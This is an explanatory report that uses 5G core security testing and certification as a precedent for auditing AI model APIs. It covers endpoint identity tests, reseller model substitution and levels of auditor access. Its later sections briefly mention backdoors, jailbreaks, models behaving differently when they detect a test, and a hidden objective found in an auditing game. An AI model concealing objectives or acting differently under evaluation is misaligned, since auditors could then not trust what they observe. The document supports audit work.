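# Penetration testing of 5G service-based interfaces as a precedent for auditing AI model APIs

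## The 5G core and the model API: parts, interfaces and kinds of test

The core of a 5G mobile network is the software behind the radio masts. It recognises subscribers, sets up their data sessions and keeps track of their phones as they move. In 5G, separate programs called network functions (NFs) do this work. Each has a standardised job and offers services to the others through a standardised web (HTTP/2) interface, called a service-based interface (SBI). The overall design is called the service-based architecture (SBA). Lionel Morand, writing as chair of the standards group that specifies core-network protocols, contrasts this design with the older core, a "walled garden" of protocols peculiar to telecoms. The new functions run on ordinary cloud hardware and use the same web techniques as online shops, so they can have the same kinds of security fault.

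Two organisations shape how the industry tests for such faults. 3GPP, a partnership of seven standards bodies from Asia, Europe and North America, writes the technical specifications for mobile networks, including the Security Assurance Specifications (SCAS). Each SCAS lists security requirements and test cases for one class of network product. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, maintains the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS). Under NESAS, auditors examine how a vendor develops its products, and authorised laboratories test the products against SCAS documents.

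A model API is the interface through which customers send requests to an AI model and receive its outputs. Like the 5G core, it consists of programs behind a web interface. Regulators and large customers have reasons to want outsiders to audit it, but no testing regime for it is as settled as the telecom one. A model endpoint is one address of a model API, together with whatever model version, filters and settings are in use there. Which parts of the telecom regime apply to an endpoint depends on what happens to a request on its way through each system.

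### A request through the 5G core

When a phone is switched on, it sends a registration request to the mobility function (AMF), which then calls other functions over service-based interfaces to authenticate the subscriber (Ramachandran, Csikor and Divakaran, 2026, *DRISHTI*). One of these is the data-management function (UDM), which stores subscription data. The phone never contacts the UDM directly. The example used here is the call from the AMF to the UDM.

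Both functions first have to register with the network repository function (NRF), the core's directory. In a draft 3GPP change to the NRF's interface, a registration contains a unique identity for the running copy of the program, its type and its status. It can also include the number of seconds between "heart-beat" messages, which the NRF uses to check that the function is still running.

3GPP's *Security architecture and procedures for 5G system* (2026) also makes the NRF the authorisation server under OAuth 2.0, a common web standard for granting limited access. In that role, the NRF issues access tokens, which are signed, time-limited statements of which service a caller may use.

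Before the NRF issues any token, it and the AMF authenticate each other, normally by mutual TLS. TLS is the encryption protocol that web browsers use for secure connections. In mutual TLS, the caller presents a certificate as well as the server, whereas on the ordinary web only the server does. Ericsson's *Security for 5G service based architecture* explains that this requires a certificate authority to issue a certificate to every communicating endpoint.

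The AMF then requests a token, giving its own identity and type, the type of function it wants to call and the name of the service. The NRF compares the identity and type with the AMF's certificate or its stored profile, and stops if they differ. It then checks whether the AMF may use the service, taking into account network slices, the logically separate networks that an operator runs on shared equipment. If the AMF is allowed to use the service, the NRF returns a token that names the issuer, the caller, the function or type of function to call, the permitted service and an expiry time. The operator can limit the token further to particular operations or data. 3GPP provides no way to revoke a token, so the choice of expiry time matters a great deal.

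Now the AMF can call the UDM. It sends an HTTP/2 request that includes the token, with any data in the body as JSON, a text format made of named fields. The UDM makes these checks before it does anything else:

1. The issuer named in the token is an NRF that may issue tokens for this function.
2. The signature is valid, so nobody has altered the token.
3. The caller named in the token matches the identity in the caller's TLS certificate.
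4. The token is for this function or its type and, where the token lists slices, for at least one that the function serves.
5. The permitted service covers the requested operation.
6. The token has not expired.

If every check succeeds, the UDM carries out the request. If one fails, it returns a standard OAuth error.

The third check ties the token to its owner, so a thief who copies the token still needs the certificate's private key to use it. This check applies only when the two functions connect directly. Operators may also route calls through a proxy, in which case each pair of adjacent nodes authenticates separately. 3GPP acknowledges that the caller and receiver then do not authenticate each other. With only hop-by-hop security, the NRF cannot verify that the function named in a proxy's token request approved it. The caller can optionally sign a short-lived statement that lets the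 NRF or the receiving function authenticate it as the original caller.

Operators do not have to use all of this protection. Chen, Preatoni and colleagues (2025) correctly observe in *Cross-Service Token* that TLS is not mandatory in the core. However, under the 3GPP specifications republished by the European standards body ETSI (2025), every function must support TLS, and the operator must use it inside its own network unless other means secure that network, which can include physical protection of the links. Support for tokens is also mandatory, but an operator can rely on locally configured permissions instead. 3GPP requires an operator that does use tokens to protect the transport layer as well. Two operators can therefore run the same tested product with quite different defences.

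### A request through a model API

No body comparable to 3GPP specifies how a model API works internally. Each provider builds its own serving stack (the software and hardware between the customer's request and the model's weights) and publishes only part of the design. The order below is typical, though a provider may merge or omit steps.

The customer's program sends an HTTPS request with a JSON body. The body names a model and contains the conversation so far, settings such as a cap on the answer's length, and perhaps a list of tools the model may call. A secret string, the API key, identifies the customer. A gateway looks up the account for that key, enforces limits on spending and the number of requests, checks that the fields have the right form, and forwards the request to machines that run the named model.

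An input filter may then check the text for prohibited content. Some filters are lists of patterns, but many are small learned models that return a score. The provider sets the score above which a request is blocked or goes to a human reviewer.

Next the stack joins the customer's text to the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the provider, the customer's developers or both. The model receives the combined text as a single sequence of short pieces, which are also called tokens but are unrelated to access tokens. Markers show where the system prompt ends and the user's text begins, but no separate mechanism in the computation gives the system prompt priority. If the model follows the system prompt over a user who contradicts it, it does so because training made that likely.

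The inference engine, the program that runs the model on specialised processors, commonly groups requests from many customers into one batch and caches intermediate results to save work. From the sequence so far, the weights (the billions of numbers fixed in training) yield a score $z_i$ for every possible next piece of text. The engine turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

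It draws one piece at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. $T$ is the temperature setting. A low value concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring pieces, and a high value spreads it out. Because of the random draw, the same request can produce different answers. Small rounding differences between batches can also change the answer, even at very low temperature.

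An output filter may check the answer on its way back, sometimes after the customer has started receiving it. The answer can also be a tool call, which is structured text that names a function to run, such as a web search, and gives its inputs. Either the customer's software or the provider's runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model. One question from a user can therefore cause many passes through the weights, with ordinary software acting on the outside world between them.

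### Where the paths match and where they part

| | 5G core | Model API |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the caller | Certificates on both sides; the token must match the caller's certificate | Secret key; usually only the server has a certificate |
| Limits on the caller | Service or operation named in the token | Permissions and quotas of the account |
| Form of the request | Machine-readable files from 3GPP | The provider's own schema |
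| Parts in between | Optional proxy | Gateway and filters |
| Shared infrastructure | Cloud hosts; slices on common equipment | Processors, batches and caches that serve many customers |
| Origin of the answer | Code written to a specification | Learned weights and a random draw |

Most rows describe familiar web engineering, and a tester who knows one column could work in the other. The first row is a looser match than it looks. With most API keys, a thief needs only the key to pose as the customer, but a token stolen in the core is of little use without the matching private key.

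A service-based interface also connects programs that usually belong to the same operator, while a model API serves thousands of outside customers. The network exposure function (NEF), the gateway through which a 5G core offers selected services to outside applications, is more like a model API. Even there, 3GPP requires certificates from both sides when the application is outside the operator's domain. Still, the core is less isolated than it was. Chen and colleagues point out that Telefónica Germany and Boost Mobile have moved core services to public clouds, and their study assumes an attacker who already controls one network function or holds a valid token.

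The model gateway closely parallels the proxy in the 5G core. Once the gateway has checked the API key, the machines behind it commonly accept its identification of the customer without verifying it themselves. An auditor of either system can ask which component verified an identity and which components only rely on that check.

The last row of the table shows the main difference between the 5G core and the model API. 3GPP publishes its interfaces as machine-readable OpenAPI files, which list the operations a service offers and the inputs and outputs of each. Morand counts more than 200 of these files. Chen and colleagues generated test inputs from 48 such files and treated 3GPP's specifications as the definition of correct behaviour, so they could check responses against those specifications.

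A model API has a schema too, but it typically requires only that the model's answer, the part that matters most, be a string of text. A sound medical answer and a dangerous one both meet that requirement. Someone has to decide separately what a good answer would be and then judge whether the model gave one.

Both the software around the model and the model itself involve some behaviour that can be checked against fixed rules and some that requires judgement. A learned input filter runs among the gateway programs, but no written rule determines how it classifies a particular sentence. The model's weights produce tool calls, but conventional code can check whether this user may run this tool on this file, much as the UDM checks the scope of a token. Testers also have to exercise judgement in the 5G core, because 3GPP leaves some verification steps "implementation specific", including how the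 NRF compares the details in a directory search with the caller's stored profile.

### Kinds of test

A *conformance test* checks whether a product does what a written specification requires. The specification states the expected result (for example, that a function must refuse a token meant for another service), so two competent laboratories should reach the same verdict. But the test cannot find a fault that no requirement covers.

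A *penetration test* is an authorised attempt to find and demonstrate weaknesses, without being limited to a fixed list of requirements. *Penetration Testing of 5G Core Network Web Technologies* (Giambartolomei, Barceló and colleagues, 2024), for example, identifies threats using STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist of six kinds of attack ranging from impersonation to gaining excess privileges, and then applies general web-security tools to three open-source 5G cores. A successful attack proves that a fault exists, but an unsuccessful one proves little, since a better tester or another week might have found something.

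AI companies often use "red teaming" for both attacking the serving stack and coaxing the model into bad outputs. The first is a penetration test in the telecom sense. The second is closer to a *behaviour test*, which examines a model's outputs and actions rather than the software that serves it. A buyer who commissions "red teaming" without specifying which may get only one of them.

A *process audit* examines how an organisation works rather than the product it makes. In GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2025), the vendor documents its procedures for building and maintaining equipment, assesses them and signs a claim that they meet the scheme's requirements. An audit team then reads the documents and normally visits the site to see whether staff follow them. One unmet requirement makes the whole result non-compliant. Because good procedures can still produce a bad product,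 a laboratory also tests the product and checks evidence that the vendor built it by the audited process.

*Certification* is a formal statement by a body, based on evidence, that a product or process met stated requirements. The evidence may come from any of the activities above, and a certificate is no more reliable than that evidence. NESAS produces an audit report and an evaluation report. Whether anyone issues a certificate based on them depends on the scheme that adopts NESAS.

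### Grades of access

A tester's findings also depend on their level of access. With *black-box access*, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. *Grey-box access* adds some internal information, such as logs or a design document. For a model, this might be the system prompt or the filter scores that customers never see. *White-box access* gives the tester the full internals, meaning source code or, for a model, the weights.

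Telecom testing uses all three grades, which suit different faults. Ramachandran and colleagues describe CoreCrisis, a system that uses black-box runs to learn how a core handles registration and then sends the core altered messages. Their own method works from source code. A black-box tester of a 5G core also has an advantage unmatched in AI testing, because 3GPP's public specifications describe what each function should do.

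White-box testers can read the rules in a network function's source code, but they cannot read a model's rules from its weights. In the source code of the UDM, an engineer can find the line that compares a token's expiry time with the clock and check whether it is right. A model's weights are billions of numbers, with no line that tells the model to refuse a request. Researchers can still measure and alter the model's internal activity, and weights allow experiments that an API does not.

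Access to a system's full internals can also leave a tester without the settings in use. Ramachandran and colleagues note that source code alone does not show whether an operator has turned on encryption for the link between the base stations and the core. Similarly, a tester who has a model's weights cannot tell from them which filters and system prompt a live endpoint uses.

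## Fixing what is under test

Before a telecom laboratory runs any SCAS test, it has to put the product into a defined state. The rules are in 3GPP's *Catalogue of general security assurance requirements* (2025), which collects the tests that many classes of network product share. Separate documents add the tests peculiar to one class, such as the UDM. The laboratory takes a named version of one vendor's product and prepares it as follows:

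1. It installs the hardware and software correctly and powers the product on, in a real or simulated network.
2. It establishes communication over all the standardised interfaces and the management interfaces, as the vendor's documentation describes.
3. It switches on non-standard optional interfaces and all optional capabilities, unless the documentation explicitly marks them as "not recommended".
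4. If a test requires a change of configuration, it restores the original state before the next test.

The rule on optional features stops a vendor from getting a cleaner result by submitting a stripped-down configuration, because the vendor would have to advise its customers in writing against using any feature it wanted left out.

Many network functions now run on hardware that their vendor does not supply. For these virtualised products, 3GPP also expects the vendor to document the supporting environment, and the laboratory has to provide it. A party the operator trusts must sign the software images, and the tester checks that the management system rejects a tampered one. An operator can therefore confirm that it is starting the same image the laboratory tested, provided the test report identifies that image. (Matching the image to its source code is a separate problem.)

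3GPP also limits the scope of the tests, stating that "SCAS testing is not about security in operations and deployments." The tests do not cover operators' own guidelines or the details of any particular network. This exclusion works in telecoms because the vendor sells the product and the operator is responsible for the deployment. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI is both vendor and operator. If an auditor of its API copied the telecom exclusion, the live deployment would go untested, and no second company would be responsible for securing it.

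### Four targets behind one model name

Someone who commissions an audit of "the model" could mean at least four things.

| Target | What identifies it | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A cryptographic hash of the files | The whole serving stack |
| Dated snapshot | A version name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 | Hardware, compression, inference engine, filters |
| Endpoint | Address, snapshot, settings and date | The instructions and tools that customers add |
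| Finished product | Product version, settings and date | Other products that use the same endpoint |

The weights are the easiest part to hold constant during a test but the furthest from what people use, while the finished product is the closest to what people use and the hardest to hold constant. In April 2026 Anthropic traced a month of complaints about Claude Code, its programming product, to three changes, none of which affected the API. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and added a system-prompt instruction to keep answers short. Removing lines from the prompt one at a time later revealed a 3% drop on one evaluation. An auditor who tested only the API that month could have correctly reported that it was working and missed all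 three changes.

The reasoning bug also shows a drawback of the telecom rule about restoring state. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and then persisted for the rest of the session. A tester who started every test case in a fresh session would have missed it. An audit of a product that keeps history needs some long, interrupted sessions as well as clean ones.

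The rule about enabling every option also needs adapting, because some settings are mutually exclusive. A tester can enable web search and file uploads together, but cannot run a model at low and high reasoning effort at the same time. Each such setting adds another configuration to test or explicitly exclude.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure faults

Even a precise snapshot name can cover several different systems. Anthropic serves Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and runs it on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It applies what it calls "strict equivalence standards" so that customers should get the same quality whichever hardware handles their requests, but in August and early September 2025 the quality varied. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), by Sam McAllister, attributes this to three overlapping faults.

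A routing fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a different context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The fault affected 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August. After a change in load balancing, it affected 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A misconfiguration of TPU servers corrupted the output of Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August and of Sonnet 4 until 2 September. A compiler bug on TPUs disrupted the step that selects the highest-scoring candidates for the next piece of text. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that this bug affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

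The symptoms differed by platform and at first looked like normal variation. An outside auditor would also have had trouble detecting them, since only about two of 250 requests to Sonnet 4 in early August would have gone to the wrong servers. Routing was "sticky", so a customer whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too, while another customer might see no fault at all. Requests from a single account were therefore not independent samples of the service. A test on one platform would not have shown whether the others were affected, because the routing fault touched fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Vertex AI and the output corruption did not reach the third-party platforms. An auditor who wants to report on "Claude Sonnet 4" has to spread the requests over accounts, times and platforms, or name the one platform tested.

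### Testing whether an endpoint serves the named model

Anthropic's faults were accidents, but a company that hosts someone else's model can save money by changing it. It might store the model's weights with fewer bits, which is called quantisation, or substitute a smaller model. Customers see only the text a model produces, so researchers have tried to identify models from their text.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a standard statistical question: do two sets of answers come from the same distribution? The auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the suspect endpoint, then estimates the distance between the two sets:

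$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the trusted copy, $z$ and $z'$ are answers from the endpoint to the same prompt, and $k$ counts the positions at which two answers agree. If both sources serve the same model, answers agree across the sources about as often as within each one, and the distance is close to zero. The auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time to learn how large a distance chance alone can produce.

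With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a difference that exists) of 77.4% against quantisation and watermarking. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They accepted either full or 16-bit precision as genuine, and 11 endpoints still failed. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B endpoint was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The code and data are public.

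Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found the same kind of test weaker on harder cases. Its power was below 20% against 8-bit versions of smaller models. It did better on larger models, but fell to chance level when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised version. Classifiers trained to tell quantised from original text were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Comparing answers word for word fails because it is too strict. Even with random sampling turned off, no API's outputs exactly matched those of a local copy across 100 prompts, probably because the hardware and software differed.

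More recent methods need much less text. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tested relays, which are resellers that pass requests on to model providers. Their probes ask the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models have habits in such choices, and the habits differ. For each of five probes, the auditor compares 50 answers from the relay with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted endpoint. A chi-squared test gives $p_j$, the probability of seeing at least as large a difference if the endpoints were the same. The auditor then combines the $J$ probes:

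$$T = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{2}-\tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan T$$

The tangent lets one revealing probe outweigh several uninformative ones. If four probes give $p_j = 0.5$ and one gives 0.001, then $T$ is about 64 and the combined $p$ is 0.005, low enough to flag the relay. Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another. For the four claimed models whose costs they analysed, the verdict was correct more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents.

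These figures are for complete substitution. A relay that recognised the probes could send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheap one. The test can also reject the right model because a setting has changed, and it cannot distinguish a new model from an added tool or a hidden prompt. That matters to a customer accusing a reseller of fraud, but an auditor who only needs to know whether the target has changed can use a rejection whatever its cause.

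Identifying the model may not be enough to fix what is under test. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers, using a fingerprinting tool that matches answers against a library of known models. Eleven failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, yet through them it answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, against 83.82% on Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the model's reasoning budget. Under one attack, the same model scored 0.90 for harmfulness on the official API and about 0.67 through the resellers, so a safety auditor who used a reseller would have understated the risk.

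Fingerprinting can also misidentify models. When two resellers offered GPT-5, the tool identified the model as GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but the endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official API on competition mathematics. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can perform about as well on standard tasks. But a nine-billion-parameter model is unlikely to come that close to GPT-5, so the tool may have named the wrong model. On six endpoints whose models the researchers knew, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of cases without a substitution and missed 5% of substitutions.

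Reasoning effort has since become a separate subject of audits. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to check it without a reference endpoint. Most identity tests do need a reference, which seriously limits audits of frontier developers. An auditor can run the published weights of an open-weight model, but for a closed model the reference is the developer's own API, which may be what is under audit. The auditor can then compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones, which can reveal a change but not whether the first sample came from the right model.

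Stronger evidence requires the provider's help. Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the model's probabilities for each piece of text. Cai and colleagues found these much more sensitive to changes in the weights. However, checking them requires a reference copy, and Anthropic's API did not offer them in March 2025. Cai and colleagues also tried a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that can prove which code and weights it is running. It reduced throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests to a small Llama model. The trusted execution environment comes closest to telecom's signed images, but the provider has to install it, and the auditor has to trust the chip manufacturer.

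### Moonshot's tests for hosts

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many companies host them. After complaints that some hosts' versions handled tools badly, Moonshot released *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which is probably the closest thing to a conformance test for model endpoints. It sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own API on two measures.

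Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls whose inputs fit the required format. This is ordinary conformance with a written rule. Trigger similarity measures whether the host's model calls a tool in the same cases as the official one:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of requests on which both the host and the official API called a tool, $FP$ the number on which only the host did, and $FN$ the number on which only the official API did. No specification defines when a model should call a tool, so Moonshot had to base its pass mark on how much its own API's results varied between runs. Repeated runs of the official Kimi K2 Thinking averaged 76%, with a low of 75.81%, and Moonshot set the pass mark at 73%. It set the mark at 80% for the earlier K2-0905 model.

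The results of 15 November 2025 show why both similarity and tool-call format need to be measured. On K2-0905, every tool call from the host Groq was well formed, but its similarity score was 69.52%. Together AI passed on similarity, but only 71.96% of its calls fitted the format. Some of the faults lay in the software around the model. The official API renames the identifiers of earlier tool calls before the model sees them, and hosts that skipped this step could get errors from the same weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an account of debugging Kimi on a widely used inference engine, directs readers to particular revisions of the model files. The name "Kimi K2" therefore doesn't fully identify the version under test, even though anyone can download the model's weights.

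Moonshot released a broader version with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that a host must show that it enforces the required settings, such as temperature, before the benchmarks begin, much as a SCAS laboratory prepares the product before testing it. The benchmarks cover image input, long answers, tool calls and programming, and some target specific serving faults. The long mathematics test, for example, can expose cache bugs and quantisation damage that short questions do not reveal. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find problems before release, and it plans a public leaderboard.

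A telecom laboratory would notice weaknesses in this arrangement. Moonshot sells an API that competes with the hosts it grades, and it uses that API as the standard, so any fault in the API becomes part of the definition of correct behaviour. Others can repeat some of the work because half of the original tool-call test set is public and EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* reproduces the comparison in a separate evaluation tool. A pass shows only that the host reproduces Kimi faithfully, not that Kimi is safe or that the host's servers are secure.

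### What the report has to record

Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to publish the full endpoint address, claimed model version, access date and pricing tier, and to archive raw responses with data such as response times and token counts. Cai and colleagues want providers to disclose the exact version, including any quantisation. An audit report needs all of this and somewhat more:

- which of the four targets the auditor tested, and which parts of the serving stack were out of scope;
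- the host, platform, region, endpoint address and type of account;
- the model version requested and the version the API reported, plus a file hash or revision number for open weights;
- all the settings sent, including system prompt, temperature, reasoning effort and tools, and any left at their defaults;
- the hardware, quantisation, filters and hidden instructions in use, as far as the provider will disclose them;
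- the time of every request, with the raw response;
- the results of an identity test repeated during the audit, with the reference answers kept on file.

The repeated identity test serves the same purpose as telecom's signed image, but it is much weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues recommend running a few probes daily or every few thousand requests, because a host can switch models partway through a study. The stored answers also let a later reader check whether the endpoint still behaves as it did before the provider's updates.

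The auditor can observe the address, settings and dates directly. Details of hardware, quantisation and filters usually come from the provider, and the report should label them as the provider's statements unless the auditor has verified them.

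## Obtaining enough access

Telecom certification tests require more than black-box access. A laboratory needs the vendor's documentation just to put the product into the required state, and many SCAS test cases also require control of the functions around the one under test.

For example, to find out whether the UDM performs each token check, a tester has to send it tokens that are wrong in only one respect. The tester can easily get some of these by letting a valid token expire or by requesting a token for another service from the NRF. A correctly signed token with one false field is harder to get, and usually requires the NRF's signing key or a simulated NRF that the UDM trusts. The tester also needs a certificate that the UDM accepts, or the connection will fail before the UDM reads the token. Because the UDM returns a standard error when a check fails, the tester may also need the UDM's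 log to learn which check failed.

### Testing a closed commercial core

Few outsiders get all this access. In *Evaluating SCAS Tests in Closed Source 5G Core Network*, Sagratella, Bernardini and colleagues (2025) tried to run SCAS tests on a commercial core, which they call "ACME 5G Core", in an Italian energy test facility. The core came as a virtual machine that exposed only its connections to phones, base stations and outside data networks, so they could not reach the service-based interfaces inside it.

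The testers started from three SCAS documents: the general catalogue, the one for the AMF, and the one for the user-plane function (UPF), which forwards subscribers' data. They kept only the seven tests in the general catalogue that derive from 3GPP's own security requirements. They then dropped every test that needed an interface, function, setting or tool they did not have.

| SCAS document | Tests run | Why the others dropped out |
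|---|---|---|
| General catalogue | 2 of 7 | No access to service-based interfaces (4 tests); no commercial tool for sending malformed messages (1) |
| AMF | 6 of 16 | No access to neighbouring functions; no second network for handovers; features missing from the core or the phone simulator |
| UPF | 0 of 8 | No encrypted tunnel or its security parameters (3); no access to internal interfaces (3); no roaming (1); no suitable tool for malformed messages (1) |

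The four catalogue tests that needed service-based interfaces cover transport protection, token verification (two tests) and the caller's signed statement. The study therefore produced no evidence on the main defences of a service-based core. The figure of six tests for the AMF also overstates what was tested. In one of those tests, the testers could run only two of the six cases, because the other four involve intercepting or changing messages from the authentication function.

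For the remaining AMF tests, the testers wrote a proxy and placed it between a simulated base station and the AMF. The proxy could record and alter messages in transit, so they did not have to modify the product. This worked because the AMF allowed them to register a new base station. They had to restart the proxy, base station and phone by hand for each run.

The AMF passed every test that Sagratella and colleagues ran. They take this as a sign of robustness but acknowledge that their coverage was partial. They did not run 23 of the 31 tests, so the partial coverage deserves more weight than the passes.

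Lack of access also left some positive findings in doubt. A vulnerability scan run from outside, without a login, reported 16 possible faults. Such scans infer software versions from the text a service sends when a client connects. This one flagged OpenSSH 8.9, a remote-login program, as vulnerable, but Ubuntu had issued repaired builds that are still numbered 8.9. Checking which build the machine ran required logging in to it, which the testers could not do.

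The study's appendix lists every excluded test and why it was excluded. AI auditors should do the same, because a reader who sees only the tests that passed cannot tell how much of the system the auditor reached.

### Source code at the UK's Huawei centre

Telecoms also offers an example of far deeper access. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in 2010 to examine Huawei's equipment for British networks. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, Huawei indirectly owned the centre, but the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved its programme of work. The centre's 39 staff generally needed the level of security clearance that the intelligence services require. The head of the NCSC chaired the oversight board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

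The board also commissioned a yearly audit of the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters. The audit for 2020 found that six of nine hardware requests had been fulfilled late. The board saw no effect on the work, but an access agreement still needs delivery dates and someone to check that they are met.

The source code revealed faults that would have been hard to explain from outside tests. In its 2019 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board described two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The earlier one contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, and 304 partial copies. The later one had only six full copies, but appeared to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some from 2006. Reviewers also found definitions that replaced a safe memory-copying function with an unsafe one. Anyone who searched the code for the safe function's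 name would have found it in use and might have concluded that the program copied memory safely.

It was harder to prove that the shipped product had been built from the inspected source. HCSEC wanted to rebuild each product from source and show that the result was equivalent to Huawei's release. Huawei's build process made this difficult because build machines held remnants of earlier builds, some compilers could produce different output from the same input, and components with the same version number differed significantly. Huawei had managed a repeatable build of one product, a broadband device, but no UK operator could deploy that version.

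A year later, the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported that the centre had verified eight builds, though as a "bespoke project" rather than a routine output of Huawei's process. The UK's four operators were running five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, so reviewers had to analyse a different codebase for each operator. Huawei then committed to providing equivalence for all official releases of its carrier products sold in the UK from December 2020.

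GSMA's *Huawei RAN NESAS Audit Report Summary Report* (2020) rates Huawei's base-station development as compliant on source code review, automated builds and control of the build environment. This contrasts with HCSEC's 2019 findings but does not contradict them, because the software versions and dates differ. The NESAS auditors also assessed Huawei's procedures, whereas HCSEC examined the software Huawei produced.

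An AI auditor who receives a copy of a model's weights has to check that they are the weights used to serve customers, just as HCSEC had to check that the source code it reviewed matched the software Huawei deployed. Comparing file hashes is much easier than rebuilding Huawei's software, provided the auditor can trust the hash from the live server.

### The case for more than black-box access

Most outside audits of AI models have used far less access than HCSEC had. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that this limits what auditors can find. Auditors can try only a tiny share of a model's possible inputs, and they have to guess which ones matter. Ordinary test sets can miss backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and unusual jailbreaks. A black-box auditor also cannot test a filter separately from the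 model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

With white-box access, auditors can also search for failures systematically using gradients, which measure how small changes to the input or weights would affect the output. They can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on a few examples, which can bring back abilities that safety training had only suppressed. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, source code, training data and the results of internal tests.

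Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard black-box access to the trained model as the minimum an auditor needs. Training data alone is not enough, because the same data can produce models that behave differently. The same is true of the training procedure, or the architecture without the weights. Only the trained model provides evidence about the system that customers will use. Black-box access also exposes few secrets, and an auditor can reuse the same test after the developer changes the model's design.

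Black-box results match the system's behaviour in practice only if the provider treats the auditor like any other customer and the model does not act differently when it detects a test. Their claim that the results are certain to match is therefore too strong.

Their more useful contribution concerns who has to prove what. Let $g(f)$ measure how far a system $f$ exceeds a legal limit, so that $f$ complies if $g(f) \le 0$. An audit can begin from either of two presumptions:

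$$H_0: g(f) \le 0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad J_0: g(f) > 0$$

Under $H_0$, the auditor presumes compliance and needs evidence to overturn this, so the company gains by releasing as little as possible. Under $J_0$, the auditor presumes non-compliance, and the company must supply enough evidence to show that it complies. New York City requires "statistically significant" bias audits of automated hiring tools without stating which presumption applies. Under $H_0$, a fair tool could never satisfy that wording, because a statistical test can reject its starting presumption but cannot confirm it. NESAS in effect uses $J_0$, since the vendor must show that it meets every requirement.

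The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests are sometimes insufficient, for instance when an auditor has to judge a developer's intentions. They differ from Casper and colleagues on how much access an auditor should have by default. Cen and Alur would have the auditor work out what further access a particular question requires, and they think access to the entire training pipeline is often unnecessary.

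An auditing game run by Marks and colleagues in 2025 provides some direct evidence that access affects what auditors find. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team limited to the API did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the comparison does not show which one made the difference.

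### Three levels of access

"Black-box" is a poor contract term, because it can cover very different arrangements. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, break access down into what the evaluator can do with the model, what the company discloses and how long the evaluator has. They then define three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before:

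| Level | Model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, training checkpoints, versions without safety training, raw reasoning, filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, design and performance of filters | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log probabilities, control of sampling, filter responses | Tool configurations, methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
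| AL3 | Activations, gradients, direct access to filters | Detailed data breakdown, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

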